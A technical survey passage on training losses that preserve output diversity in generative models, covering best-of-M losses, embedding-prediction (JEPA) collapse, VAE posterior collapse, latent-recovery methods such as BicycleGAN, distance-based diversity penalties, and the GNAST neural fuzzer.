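The argument against output reconstruction assumes that the generator's noise is independent of the target. If an encoder sees y and passes the sign of y to the generator as a latent code, the generator can output the right number every time, with zero loss and full variety. An autoencoder can therefore use a reconstruction loss without averaging different targets, provided its code distinguishes them. Lee and colleagues so limit their proof to generators without such a code.

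### Penalising only the best of several outputs

Guttenberg and colleagues suggest another way to keep a distance loss from penalizing variety. The generator produces M outputs for the same input, and the loss counts only the one closest to the target. In the ±1 example, correct sampling fails only if all M outputs have the wrong sign, so the expected squared error is 4/2ᴹ, which is 1 for M = 2 and 0.5 for M = 3. Always answering 0 gives an error of 1 for any M, so sampling matches it with two outputs and has a lower error with three or more.

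But the loss still pulls outputs somewhat toward the average. If a generator outputs +s or −s with equal chance, the loss over M outputs is lowest at s = 1 − 2/2ᴹ, which is 0.5 for M = 2 and 0.75 for M = 3. With M = 2, outputs of ±0.5 give a loss of 0.75, lower than either correct sampling or a constant 0. With M = 10, the best s is 0.998, so the pull has practically disappeared.

A large M also stops the generator from matching the frequencies in the data. Suppose y is +1 90% of the time and the generator can output only +1 or −1. With M = 1, the best generator always outputs +1. With M = 2, it outputs +1 90% of the time, as in the data. With M = 3, the share of +1s falls to 75%, and with M = 10 it falls to 56%. In ten attempts, a few +1s are enough, so the loss is lower on average if the others cover the rare value. Guttenberg and colleagues found the same effect with continuous data. With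 many outputs and a high power of the distance as the loss, the generator spread its outputs almost evenly over the support of the data (all the values that occur), however common each value was. With few outputs and a low power, it concentrated on the most common values.

Such a loss can therefore make a generator's outputs more varied than its training data. This might be useful in a search for rare cases, but it would be a fault in a model meant to imitate the data.

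Guttenberg and colleagues warn that the method scales badly with the number of dimensions. A target made of ten independent ±1 values has 1,024 possibilities, and a correct sampler needs about 710 attempts for an even chance of matching it. With twenty values, it needs about 727,000. If M stays small, the best outputs move back toward the average. For a target with a thousand ±1 values and M = 3, a generator that outputs +s or −s independently at each position does best with s ≈ 0.03, which is almost the mean. Ordinary images have far more dimensions than that, though their pixels are not independent.

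### Averages of embeddings

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) hides part of an input and trains a network to predict the hidden part's embedding from the rest. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, argue that squared error still pulls these predictions toward an average, even though two good outputs can differ in every pixel or word and have similar embeddings. If a hidden word is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and their embeddings are +1 and −1, the best prediction is again 0, the centroid of the alternatives, which is the embedding of neither word.

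They also prove how much error must remain. If m alternatives each have a probability of at least α and their embeddings are at least Δ apart, the variance around the centroid is at least

α² · m(m − 1)/2 · Δ²

For "yes" and "no", this gives ¼ · 1 · 4 = 1, the same irreducible error as before. Pixel targets are fixed, so the model can't lower this error, but a model that produces its own target embeddings can reduce it to zero by giving "yes" and "no" the same embedding. Squared error alone doesn't prevent this failure, called representation collapse.

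Dinh and Vo trained an image version on 100,000 photographs and a text version on 100,000 sentences, with the same schedule. To estimate mutual information, they measured how well the visible part identified the hidden part's embedding among 2,048 candidates. They also tracked the effective rank of the embeddings, which indicates how many directions the embeddings spread over. They calculated it by applying the Vendi formula to the normalised eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix. The variance in the table is their estimate of how much the target embedding varies for a fixed visible part. All values are for data held out from training.

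| | Images | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual information | rose steadily | below 0.35 nats throughout |
| Effective rank | settled at about 4.7 to 4.85 | about 4.66, later 1.57 |
| Target variance at step 9,340 | 0.0059 | 0.0116 |
| Target variance late in training | 0.0017 | 0.0012 |
| Late cosine similarity between inputs | well below 1 | about 1 |

At step 9,340, the text model's validation loss spiked, and its effective rank later collapsed. By the end, almost all sentence embeddings pointed in the same direction. This collapse caused the low variance late in the text run, since the hidden words were no easier to guess than before.

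The variance figures are weak evidence that text is more ambiguous than images. For text, Dinh and Vo filled the gap with up to 16 different completions, but for images they only added noise to the same photograph. They never tried a different object in the hidden region, so the image variance could hardly have been large.

The order is also less clear than they suggest. They argue that predictability fails first and collapse follows. But in five repeated text runs, the effective rank was already close to its minimum for the first five epochs (passes over the data), and cosine similarity was near 1 for most of training. The rank rose for a while, then fell again. All five runs ended in collapse, but the runs don't show that the embeddings were healthy before the collapse.

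The models' performance on other tasks supports the main claim better. After training on three million sentences, the text JEPA classified film reviews with 50.0% accuracy, which is chance, while BERT reached 81.9%. BERT also predicts hidden words, but with cross-entropy, so it can give "yes" and "no" half the probability each. Another embedding-prediction method, BYOL, was also at chance (50.2%) when words were hidden. It reached 61.8% when a language model replaced some words instead, which left no gaps with many possible completions.

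Some methods prevent collapse by forcing the embeddings as a whole to spread out in all directions. Dinh and Vo argue that such methods wouldn't remove the centroid problem. For example, the embeddings +1 and −1 are spread out over the whole dataset, but the best prediction for a sentence that allows both is still 0. They haven't tested a text model with this kind of constraint.

### Embedding prediction added to language models

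In *LLM-JEPA*, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025) added an embedding-prediction term to a language model's usual loss. They fine-tuned models on pairs of texts with the same meaning, such as an English description and the matching regular expression (a pattern for searching text). The loss was cross-entropy plus λ times the distance between the predicted and actual embeddings of the second text. In one comparison on regular expressions, this raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 57.3% to 71.5%. That result used cosine distance, which they preferred, but squared error was nearly as good at 70.6%. For a Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, the gain was only 0.7 points.

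Dinh and Vo point out that when Huang and colleagues removed the generative loss and kept only the embedding term, accuracy was 0%. With both terms, the cross-entropy was about the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, so the embedding term didn't noticeably worsen the fit to the recorded answers. A description also nearly determines its regular expression, so there are few alternatives to average.

*LLM-JEPA* reports accuracy and embedding structure, but not output diversity. The closest thing to a diversity test is in a follow-up by the same researchers, *Semantic Tube Prediction* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026). It introduces Semantic Tube, a method that adds a loss term encouraging the model's internal states to move in a straight line as it processes a text. The researchers looked at two endings of regular expressions, `.*` and `.*.*`, which match the same text. The shorter ending was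 35 times as common in the training data. The table shows accuracy on examples with each ending.

| | `.*` | `.*.*` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy only | 29.9% | 28.0% |
| LLM-JEPA | 68.9% | 32.0% |
| Semantic Tube | 88.5% | 68.0% |

They call LLM-JEPA's preference for the common ending mode collapse. LLM-JEPA gained far more on the common ending than on the rare one, as one might expect if the embedding term treats equivalent expressions as interchangeable, but it still did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on the rare ending. The test measures whether the model learned a rare pattern, not whether repeated samples differ. Because it compares each answer with a single reference, a model that always gave the same answer to a given description could score 100% on both endings.

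Their theoretical argument for diversity has a similar gap. It treats a text as a path that follows a smooth equation, in which paths from different starting points can't cross. That would keep the answers to different prompts apart, but it would also give each prompt only one answer, because the equation allows only one path from each starting point.

*DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026) adds an embedding term to masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in hidden words over several steps. The model receives a text with 20% of its words hidden and predicts the embedding of the same text with 70% hidden, so it needs no paired data. Because the predictor receives most of the text, fewer completions are plausible than in Dinh and Vo's experiment. On grade-school mathematics, average accuracy over three runs rose from 55.1% to 58.1%, and from 65.2% to 67.1% with gentler training. The main results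 show a gain of 18.7 points on this task, but from a single run in which the ordinary model did unusually badly.

Nam also checked whether the embeddings had collapsed. Their effective rank stayed between 41 and 44, about the same as before fine-tuning, although their average dissimilarity was slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning in some tests (0.25 compared with 0.28 in one). These figures describe the embeddings of different input texts. The evaluation used greedy decoding, which gives one answer per prompt, so it couldn't have detected a change in output diversity.

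*ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) adds a memory of earlier training pairs to LLM-JEPA and reports better results on regular expressions, database queries, mathematics and factual questions. These tasks mostly have one right answer. A better test for diversity would be to sample many answers to each of a set of story prompts from models trained with and without the embedding term.

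## Penalties that make the latent code recoverable from the output

An output reconstruction loss can reduce the diversity of a generator's outputs because it compares each one with a single reference. A latent-recovery loss instead compares the code given to the generator with a second network's prediction of that code from the output. If two codes always produce the same output, the second network can't distinguish them, so the loss can fall further only if the generator makes their outputs different. This is useful because generators often learn to ignore their codes.

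### Why generators ignore their codes

For an example x and a code z, a variational autoencoder trains its encoder q(z|x) and decoder p(x|z) to maximise

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs x. The KL term penalizes use of the code, and it grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior p(z). Training raises the whole expression, which is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, log p(x).

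Suppose x is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the code is one of two equally likely symbols. If the encoder uses a different symbol for each sign, the decoder can reconstruct x perfectly, so the first term is 0. The KL term is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the encoder gives probability 1 to a symbol that has probability ½ under the prior. Subtracting it gives a total of −0.69. If the encoder instead gives each symbol probability ½ regardless of x, and the decoder gives each sign probability ½, the first term is −0.69 and the KL term is 0. The total is the same, so using the code does not improve the objective when the decoder can represent the whole distribution by itself.

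Early in training, using the code makes the total worse. The decoder hasn't yet learned what the symbols mean, so an encoder that distinguishes the signs incurs a 0.69-nat penalty without improving reconstruction, and the total is −1.39. Training therefore pushes the encoder to stop distinguishing them, which is called posterior collapse. Autoregressive decoders, which predict each token from the previous ones, are especially prone to this because they model text well without a code. *λ-VAE* also mentions deep convolutional decoders and says that some collapse occurs in most practical training runs.

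A weaker decoder may need the code. For example, a Gaussian with a fixed variance can't represent two separate values without it. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold for this case. Collapse occurs when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the data's variance in the direction where they vary most. In the ±1 example, the threshold is 1. A decoder with a larger variance treats the difference between +1 and −1 as noise. Collapse can therefore result from the objective, not only from problems in training.

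The usual fixes include changing the weight of the KL term, using a more flexible family of encoder distributions, and matching the encoder's average distribution to the prior. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Words Smile* that adjusting the KL weight during training requires careful tuning for each model. Their model uses a variational autoencoder with an autoregressive decoder to turn a sentence into a sequence of facial expressions. They added a loss for predicting the target expression from the codes alone, which forces the codes to contain information about it.

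The KL term quickly fell to nearly zero without this loss and fell more slowly with it. The loss also raised the average distance between two sequences generated for the same sentence from 7.30 to 9.35. But some of the added variety was unrealistic. Variation over time within a sequence rose from 0.38 to 0.72, compared with 0.28 in real data. Limiting sequences to 64 frames instead of 256 reduced this variation to 0.31.

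### The bound behind latent recovery

The loss of Xu and colleagues predicts the output from the code. Latent recovery goes in the other direction, and its justification is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and output,

I(z;x) = H(z) − H(z|x)

H(z|x) is the uncertainty about the code that remains once the output is known. Calculating it requires the true distribution p(z|x), which is usually unavailable, so a network called the recogniser supplies an approximation q(z|x). Its average loss is

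−E[log q(z|x)] = H(z|x) + E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z|x))]

where the average is over random codes and the outputs generated from them. Since the KL divergence is never negative, the recogniser's loss is at least H(z|x), and therefore

I(z;x) ≥ H(z) + E[log q(z|x)]

H(z) is fixed, so training can raise the bound only by making the codes easier to guess. A better recogniser brings the bound closer to the true mutual information, and more distinct outputs raise the mutual information itself.

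The table shows the bound for four equally likely codes, with H(z) = ln 4 = 1.39 nats and the best possible recogniser.

| Generator | Probability given to the correct code | E[log q] | Bound (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the code | ¼ | −1.39 | 0 |
| One output for codes 1 and 2, another for 3 and 4 | ½ | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| A different output for each code | 1 | 0 | 1.39 |

An imperfect recogniser lowers the bound. If it assigns the correct code a probability of 0.7 when all four outputs differ, the bound is 1.39 + ln 0.7 = 1.03 nats.

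Many image generators use a vector of random numbers as the code. If q is a Gaussian with mean μ(x) and fixed variance σ², then −log q(z|x) is ‖z − μ(x)‖² / (2σ²) plus a constant, so minimising the squared error on the code raises the bound. Squared error on the output favoured an average of several good outputs in the previous section. The recogniser likewise predicts the average code when several codes lead to the same output, but the generator can reduce this error by making their outputs different. For a code drawn from a standard normal distribution, a generator whose output doesn't depend on the code has an error of 1 per dimension. With the best σ², the bound is ½ ln(1/error) nats per dimension, so an error of 0.01 guarantees at least 2.3 nats.

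Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, propose a latent reconstruction loss to counter posterior collapse. Earlier methods restricted the network's architecture to guarantee that different codes remained distinguishable. The new loss replaces that restriction and is based on the properties of injective functions, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

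### Combining recovery with a likelihood loss

Cross-entropy measures how well outputs match the data, and the recovery term measures how much they depend on the code. Whether the two terms conflict depends on how training computes the likelihood. The examples below assume an ideal recogniser, so their loss is cross-entropy minus λ times the mutual information between code and output.

The likelihood loss can use an output's probability averaged over all codes. Suppose there are four equally common outputs and four codes. The average is the same whether each code always gives its own output or every code draws equally from all four, so cross-entropy is 1.39 nats in both cases. The recovery term favours the first arrangement without raising cross-entropy. Random samples are equally varied either way, but greedy decoding gives four outputs if each code has its own and only one if the codes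 make no difference.

If there are four codes but only two correct outputs, the generator can make all the codes distinguishable only by putting half its probability on wrong outputs. This raises both cross-entropy and mutual information by 0.69 nats, so it lowers the combined loss only if λ is greater than 1.

Another option is to draw a random code for each training example and score the example's probability given that code. Because the code is unrelated to the example, every code has to give probability to every correct output, and cross-entropy is lowest when the code makes no difference to the output. In the ±1 example with two codes, the combined loss keeps both codes at 50/50 when λ is at most 1. With λ = 2, one code gives +1 about 90% of the time and the other gives −1 about as often, so the overall split is still 50/50.

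When the training data contain just one answer, the modified fine-tuning losses discussed earlier all have the same one-hot minimum as cross-entropy. With two codes, the recovery term moves that minimum when λ is above about 1.44. At λ = 2, one code always gives the recorded answer, but the other gives a different answer 60% of the time. The loss doesn't measure the quality of that different answer, so a nonsensical string satisfies the recovery term equally well if it reveals the code.

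An adversarial loss avoids part of this conflict because it rewards realistic outputs without comparing them to a recorded answer. The recovery term then makes the output depend on the code. Most early experiments with latent recovery combined these two losses.

### From InfoGAN to BicycleGAN

InfoGAN (2016) trained a recogniser alongside a generator and discriminator. *Stacked Generative Adversarial Networks* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that this recogniser predicted only a small, deliberately chosen part of the generator's random input. The paper's own network, Stacked GAN, recovers all of its random input. It generates an image in stages, from a class label to abstract features and then to pixels, with new random input at each stage.

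They derive their loss from the entropy of the outputs. For a fixed input c, a deterministic generator's output depends only on z, so z and the output together have the same entropy as z alone. Subtracting the uncertainty about z that remains after seeing the output x gives

H(x|c) ≥ H(z) + E[log q(z|x)]

When all randomness comes from the latent code, being able to recover that code from the output guarantees varied outputs for a given input. Huang and colleagues used a Gaussian recogniser with fixed variance, which reduces their "entropy loss" to squared error.

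They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using a simpler generator with and without labels. With labels, the generator also had a loss that encouraged it to produce images of the requested category. The table gives the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier labels the images confidently and the labels span many categories.

| | Without noise recovery | With noise recovery |
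| --- | --- | --- |
| No labels | 6.16 | 5.40 |
| Labels | 5.40 | 7.16 |

With labels but no recovery loss, the generator produced a single image per category. Adding the recovery loss gave varied images and a higher score. Without labels, the recovery loss lowered the score, so recovering the noise doesn't always help. The score also detects collapse poorly, because ten different images, one from each category, are enough to spread the labels evenly. The generator with one image per category scored 5.40, the same as a generator with varied images.

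Huang and colleagues point out that comparing the images within a training batch might also miss this failure, because the batch contains different inputs and its images vary even if the generator ignores the noise. A penalty has to compare the outputs of several codes for the same input, or measure whether the code can be recovered from the output.

VEEGAN (2017) also used an additional encoder. *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis* (Mao, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes VEEGAN as enforcing a one-to-one mapping between noise vectors and images.

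*Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2017) introduced BicycleGAN, which combines two paths. In the autoencoder path, an encoder turns the real target image into a code, and the generator reconstructs the target from the input image and that code. A KL term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution so that random codes will also work. In the recovery path, the generator receives a random code, and the encoder is trained to recover that code from the generated image. This path doesn't compare its output with the real target, because a random code may correspond to a different but equally realistic image.

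They tested the parts separately on turning maps into satellite photographs. Realism is the percentage of trials in which people mistook the generated image for the real one after seeing each for a second, so 50% means they couldn't tell them apart. Diversity is again the average feature distance between images generated from the same map or, for real photographs, between photographs of different places.

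| | Realism | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random real photographs | 50.0% | 0.262 |
| Pix2Pix with noise | 27.9% | 0.013 |
| Autoencoder path without KL term | 13.6% | 0.204 |
| Autoencoder path | 24.9% | 0.096 |
| Autoencoder path, discriminator also sees images from random codes | 29.2% | 0.098 |
| Recovery path | 29.2% | 0.090 |
| Both paths (BicycleGAN) | 34.3% | 0.110 |

The autoencoder path without a KL term had the highest diversity among the generators but by far the lowest realism, and much of its variety consisted of visual errors. Nothing kept its codes close to a known distribution, so random codes could fall in regions the generator was never trained on.

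The recovery path's diversity score is overstated because Zhu and colleagues excluded about 15% of its outputs, which were the same image regardless of the map. A recovery loss penalises identical outputs, but it's an average over many codes, so a generator can fail on some of them and still have a fairly low loss.

The cleanest test of latent recovery compares BicycleGAN with the autoencoder path whose discriminator also saw images from random codes, since they differ only in the recovery loss. Adding this loss raised diversity by 12%, from 0.098 to 0.110, and realism by five percentage points. The size of the realism improvement is uncertain because the ranges given by the reported margins of error (±2.4 and ±2.7) nearly touch. An encoder that had seen the target image was enough to produce most of the increase in diversity over Pix2Pix, without latent recovery.

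Pajot, de Bézenac and Gallinari (2019), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Image Inpainting*, ran a similar test on photographs of faces with much or most of the image missing. Their autoencoder path gets its code from an incomplete photograph and learns to reconstruct the visible part. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower for more realistic images, and the average standard deviation of the filled-in pixels across ten codes.

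| | One patch visible: FID | Variation | 90 small patches visible: FID | Variation | 10% of pixels visible: FID | Variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial loss only | 53.9 | 0.033 | 28.4 | 0.014 | 74.8 | 0.026 |
| With recovery | 56.4 | 0.041 | 26.4 | 0.024 | 63.1 | 0.074 |
| With autoencoder path | 59.4 | 0.046 | 20.4 | 0.024 | 69.7 | 0.058 |
| With both | 54.6 | 0.065 | 19.1 | 0.035 | 70.2 | 0.109 |

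Recovery increased variation in every case, by 26% to 185%, and the combination increased it further. This is better evidence for latent recovery than the Pix2Pix comparison, because every row has the same adversarial loss and none penalises the distance to a complete reference image. The effect on realism was mixed.

### Codes hidden in imperceptible detail

A generator can make its code recoverable without making its outputs visibly different. BicycleGAN's code is eight numbers, which take up 128 bits at 16 bits each. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, so the generator could store the whole code by changing the last bit of fewer than one in a thousand of them. The recogniser could recover the code perfectly, but the images would look identical to a person. A discriminator may not detect the changes either, since the last bits of real photographs are close to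 random.

When Zhu and colleagues trained the generator and encoder together on the recovery loss, the two networks hid the code instead of learning meaningful variation. The researchers therefore updated only the generator on this loss and kept the encoder fixed during that step. The encoder learned from real images in the autoencoder path, where the code had to help reconstruct visible features. Pajot and colleagues say they added an autoencoder path to avoid the same problem, citing earlier work on image generators that hid information in their outputs.

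Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019) explain in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* when recovering the code does require a noticeable change in the output. If an encoder E recovers the code perfectly, then E(G(z)) = z. Differentiating both sides shows that the encoder's slope times the generator's slope is 1. If the encoder's slope is at most 10, the output must change by at least 0.1 per unit of code. Yang and colleagues assume that a good encoder's result doesn't change much when the image changes slightly. A code hidden in tiny changes violates this assumption, because an encoder with a slope of 1,000 can recover it from changes of only 0.001 per unit of code.

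### Penalties on the distance between outputs

A more direct approach is to generate two outputs for the same input and reward the distance between them. Mao and colleagues' mode-seeking loss maximises

d(G(c, z₁), G(c, z₂)) / d(z₁, z₂)

where c is the input and d is a distance. Dividing by the distance between the codes means that even similar codes should give noticeably different images. Yang and colleagues independently proposed nearly the same ratio, with an optional upper limit to keep training stable. Neither method needs an encoder. In Mao and colleagues' tests, a training step took 0.122 seconds, as with ordinary Pix2Pix, compared with 0.192 for BicycleGAN.

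Liu, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *DivCo* that images with nearly identical codes should look alike, so it's a mistake to push every pair of images apart. Their contrastive loss compares one image with a second from a nearby code and ten from more distant codes. The loss is lowest when the first two images have features similar to each other and unlike those of the other ten.

The table shows results on Facades, where the task is to turn a plan of windows, doors and walls into a photograph of a building. FID depends on evaluation details, so scores are comparable only within a study.

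| | Mao and colleagues: FID | Diversity | Yang and colleagues: FID | Diversity | Liu and colleagues: FID | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No diversity term | 139.2 | 0.0003 | 85.1 | 0.01 | not tested | not tested |
| BicycleGAN | 98.9 | 0.141 | 63.0 | 0.15 | 80.3 | 0.236 |
| Distance ratio | 92.8 | 0.189 | 57.2 | 0.18 | 78.3 | 0.268 |
| Contrastive | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 76.0 | 0.253 |

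The distance ratio gave the most diverse images in all three studies, and its FID was slightly better than BicycleGAN's. Liu and colleagues' comparison is the most informative because they replaced only BicycleGAN's latent-recovery loss.

The advantage didn't carry over to satellite photographs. With the same replacements, Liu and colleagues found an FID of 130.7 for latent recovery, 170.0 for the distance ratio and 109.5 for the contrastive loss. Diversity was 0.247, 0.231 and 0.254, in the same order. The distance ratio sometimes made a code produce the same pattern whatever the input. The ratio doesn't reward relevance to the input, so a generator can satisfy it by turning each code into a fixed texture.

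Results for translating dogs into cats show how much these comparisons depend on the baseline. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, DRIT, an image generator that already had a latent-recovery loss, had a diversity of 0.102 and an FID of 62.9. Adding the distance ratio improved these to 0.214 and 29.6. But when Liu and colleagues ran unmodified DRIT, it scored 0.193 and 30.4. Replacing its recovery loss with the distance ratio gave 0.206 and 27.5, a much smaller improvement.

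Too much weight on distance ruins the images. Mao and colleagues varied it on Facades:

| Weight | FID | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 135.0 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 126.3 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 88.4 | 0.093 |
| 1 | 92.5 | 0.189 |
| 3 | 338.5 | 0.139 |

At a weight of 3, training became unstable and both diversity and quality fell. Yang and colleagues also saw FID rise to 191 at their highest weight, while diversity was only 0.20, compared with 0.18 at their usual setting.

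A generator can also increase the distance between outputs without adding new kinds of variation, for example by varying only the brightness of an image and exaggerating that difference. *Normalized Diversification* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by dividing each distance between two codes or two outputs by the sum of the distances from the same sample. It then penalizes pairs whose outputs are closer than their codes after this division.

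For example, suppose three codes are equally far apart, so that each normalised distance is ½. If their outputs have brightness levels of 0, 1 and 2, the normalised distances from the darkest output are ⅓ and ⅔, and the first is 1/6 below its target of ½. Levels of 0, 100 and 200 give the same shortfall, so increasing the brightness range doesn't reduce the penalty. To remove it, the generator has to vary something besides brightness until all three outputs are equally far apart. Training still pushes outputs apart because it treats the sums used to normalise the distances as constants when it computes the gradient.

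Latent recovery has a similar weakness, since it rewards any difference that identifies the code. In the four-code example, four copies of a story that differ only in punctuation can give the full 1.39 nats, just as four stories with different plots can. So high mutual information doesn't mean that the variety matters to anyone.

### The size of the code

Mutual information between the code and the output can't exceed the entropy of the code. With four codes, the limit is 1.39 nats, and a deterministic generator can produce at most four outputs per input. A decoder that samples its tokens can produce more, but the recovery term doesn't reward the extra variety once every code is perfectly recoverable. The term also doesn't reward novelty over time, so a generator that returns the same four outputs every day still gets the highest possible score.

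A vector of continuous numbers has no such small limit. Zhu and colleagues compared codes with 2, 8 and 256 numbers and used 8. They found that very short codes may limit variety, while very long ones make random sampling difficult.

Yang and colleagues tested different code lengths on Facades. As the latent code grew from 8 to 32, 64 and 256 numbers, BicycleGAN's FID rose from 63 to 79, 94 and 111, while diversity increased only from 0.15 to 0.17. With their distance penalty, FID rose only from 57 to 61, and diversity stayed at 0.18. They attribute BicycleGAN's decline to the difficulty of matching the encoder's codes to the prior. If they are right, the autoencoder path causes the decline, not the recovery path, which always draws its codes from the prior. Testing the recovery path alone at different code lengths would settle this.

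### Image generators that work with tokens

More recent image generators often represent an image as a grid of tokens from a fixed list, called a codebook. *Deconstructing Generative Diversity* (Wu, Zhao and Liu, 2025) investigated where the variety in the outputs of three such models comes from. LlamaGen produces tokens one after another, aMUSEd starts with all tokens masked and reveals them in random groups, and VQ-Diffusion gradually turns noise into tokens.

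They distinguish between path diversity, which comes from the sequence of steps that leads to an image, and execution diversity, which comes from sampling the tokens once that sequence is fixed. If X is the prompt, P the path and Z the finished grid of tokens,

H(Z|X) = H(P|X) + H(Z|P,X) − H(P|Z,X)

The first two terms on the right are path diversity and execution diversity. The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the path once the image is known.

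To separate the two sources, Wu and colleagues made each model always choose the most likely token but kept its other randomness. LlamaGen's diversity dropped to zero because token sampling is its only source of randomness. aMUSEd's diversity fell significantly, and VQ-Diffusion's barely changed. In one analysis of VQ-Diffusion, random token sampling added only 0.005 to a diversity score of 0.755, while access to the full codebook instead of a subset added 0.080.

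VQ-Diffusion's starting noise and later random steps therefore function much like a latent code, and the model uses them without a recovery loss. A recovery loss may be more useful for a generator like LlamaGen. If such a generator is given a code, it has little reason to use it, because it can already produce varied images by sampling tokens. Wu and colleagues didn't test this, since they changed only how trained models sample.

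Their path diversity also doesn't measure how much randomness reaches the image. H(P|X) can be large even if a model ignores most of its noise, because many paths can then lead to the same image. The last term in the formula corrects for this, but Wu and colleagues mostly omit it, arguing that it's small when the image reveals the path. This assumption is doubtful for diffusion models, because a finite grid of tokens can't reveal every detail of continuous noise. The mutual information between path and image would be a better measure, and a recogniser could provide a lower bound on it.

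## A generator of software tests that kept finding new outputs

The image generators in the previous section learned from fixed sets of photographs. Joffe and Clark's test generator, GNAST (Generative Network for Automated Software Testing), started with no data and trained on a selection of its own outputs. It collapsed when trained with cross-entropy alone, but apparently not when the loss also included a latent-recovery term.

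GNAST is a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of strange inputs to try to make it crash. Earlier neural fuzzers learned from examples. In *Learn&Fuzz* (2017), Godefroid, Peleg and Singh trained a network on PDF files to test the PDF parser in Microsoft's Edge browser. They note that a model that learns the format well produces files that the parser handles correctly, but a fuzzer also needs files that break the rules. Joffe and Clark object to the need for examples, because anyone who already has a representative collection of inputs could test the program on those.

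### One round of the loop

Each round of GNAST has six steps:

1. The generator turns a batch of codes into strings. In the first round, the codes are random noise and the network is untrained, so the strings are gibberish.
2. The program under test runs on each string, and a profiler records an execution trace, a rough count of how often the run passed from one decision point to another. A trace has about 64,000 entries, each with one of eight values.
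3. A variational autoencoder compresses each trace into a code.
4. A ranking algorithm keeps the 5,000 most unusual traces, together with their codes and the strings that caused them.
5. The autoencoder trains on the kept traces, and the generator learns to produce each kept string from the code of its trace.
6. The codes of the traces, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, become the generator's next inputs.

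The profiler comes from American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a widely used fuzzer that randomly changes existing inputs and keeps those that cause new behaviour.

The ranking algorithm, farthest-first traversal, starts with the two codes that are farthest apart, then repeatedly adds the code farthest from its nearest chosen neighbour. Suppose five traces have the codes 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10. The algorithm takes 0 and 10, then 6, which is 4 away from its nearest chosen neighbour, then 2 and finally 1. If there is room for only three, it keeps 0, 6 and 10. However many codes it keeps, the smallest distance between any two of them is at least half the largest possible for a set of that size.

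This selection prevents near-duplicates from filling the training set. *FuzzAug* (2024), which trains test generators on data from an ordinary fuzzer, also has to handle near-duplicates. Consecutive fuzzing inputs differ only slightly, which makes the trained model repeat itself, so FuzzAug shuffles the inputs and samples from them. GNAST instead compares how the program handles each string. Strings that the program rejects in the same way have the same code, so all but one of them fall to the end of the ranking.

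### Three versions of the loss

The generator outputs probabilities for 129 symbols (128 ASCII characters and padding) at each of 512 positions in a string, then draws each character independently. When Joffe and Clark instead took the most likely character at every position, an untrained generator gave nearly the same string for every code.

Let z be the code given to the generator, and ẑ the code of the trace that the resulting string causes. The loss is

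−Σ log p(xᵢ) + |ẑ − z|

where the xᵢ are the characters of the kept string. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second, the code term, is a latent-recovery loss in which the program and the autoencoder together act as the recogniser. (The formula has an absolute difference, but the text calls it a mean squared error.) The two terms don't conflict on the kept strings. If the generator reproduces one exactly, the program normally follows the same path as before, so ẑ matches z apart from the added noise.

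Joffe and Clark tested GNAST on xmllint, which checks XML files, sparse, a parser for the C language, and cJSON, a parser for the JSON data format. They compared three losses:

| Loss | New outputs | Crashes in sparse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy only | Varied at first, then settled on preferred outputs | None in five runs |
| Code term only | Very few, perhaps by coincidence; training did not appear to converge | Not reported |
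| Both | Still appearing after 96 hours, for all three programs | Found, apparently in all five runs |

Diversity counted as lost if 20 rounds brought no new trace, but the 96-hour result is about new inputs, which are a much weaker sign of diversity. Even a generator that gives its top choice for each character a 99% probability produces its most likely 512-character string only 0.6% of the time (0.99⁵¹²), so nearly every string it samples differs from that one. New traces are better evidence, but they can also be trivial. If ten entries of the trace can each take any of eight values, there are over a billion possible traces, and the program may reach no new code in any of them.

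The crashes are therefore the most convincing result. AFL, like GNAST, found crashes only in sparse. GNAST had found none there without the code term, so Joffe and Clark retrained it five times with the term and five times without to confirm the effect. None of the runs without the term found a crash. Joffe and Clark don't state how many of the runs with it did, but their wording implies that all five did. If so, Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.008, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the code term made no difference. With four successes p would be 0.048, and with three it would be 0.17.

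Cross-entropy alone may still be able to find crashes, even though all five runs failed. If each run had a 45% chance of finding one, all five would fail about 5% of the time. Crash counts also measure diversity only indirectly. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compared several fuzzers and found that MDPFuzz triggered the most crashes, but they were mostly similar.

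### How the loop runs out of new traces

GNAST's exploration depends on imperfect copying. A generator that assigns 99% probability to each character it copies changes about five characters in a string of 512, much as AFL makes small random changes to inputs that worked before. At 99.9%, it changes about 0.5 characters per string on average, and about 60% of the strings come out unchanged.

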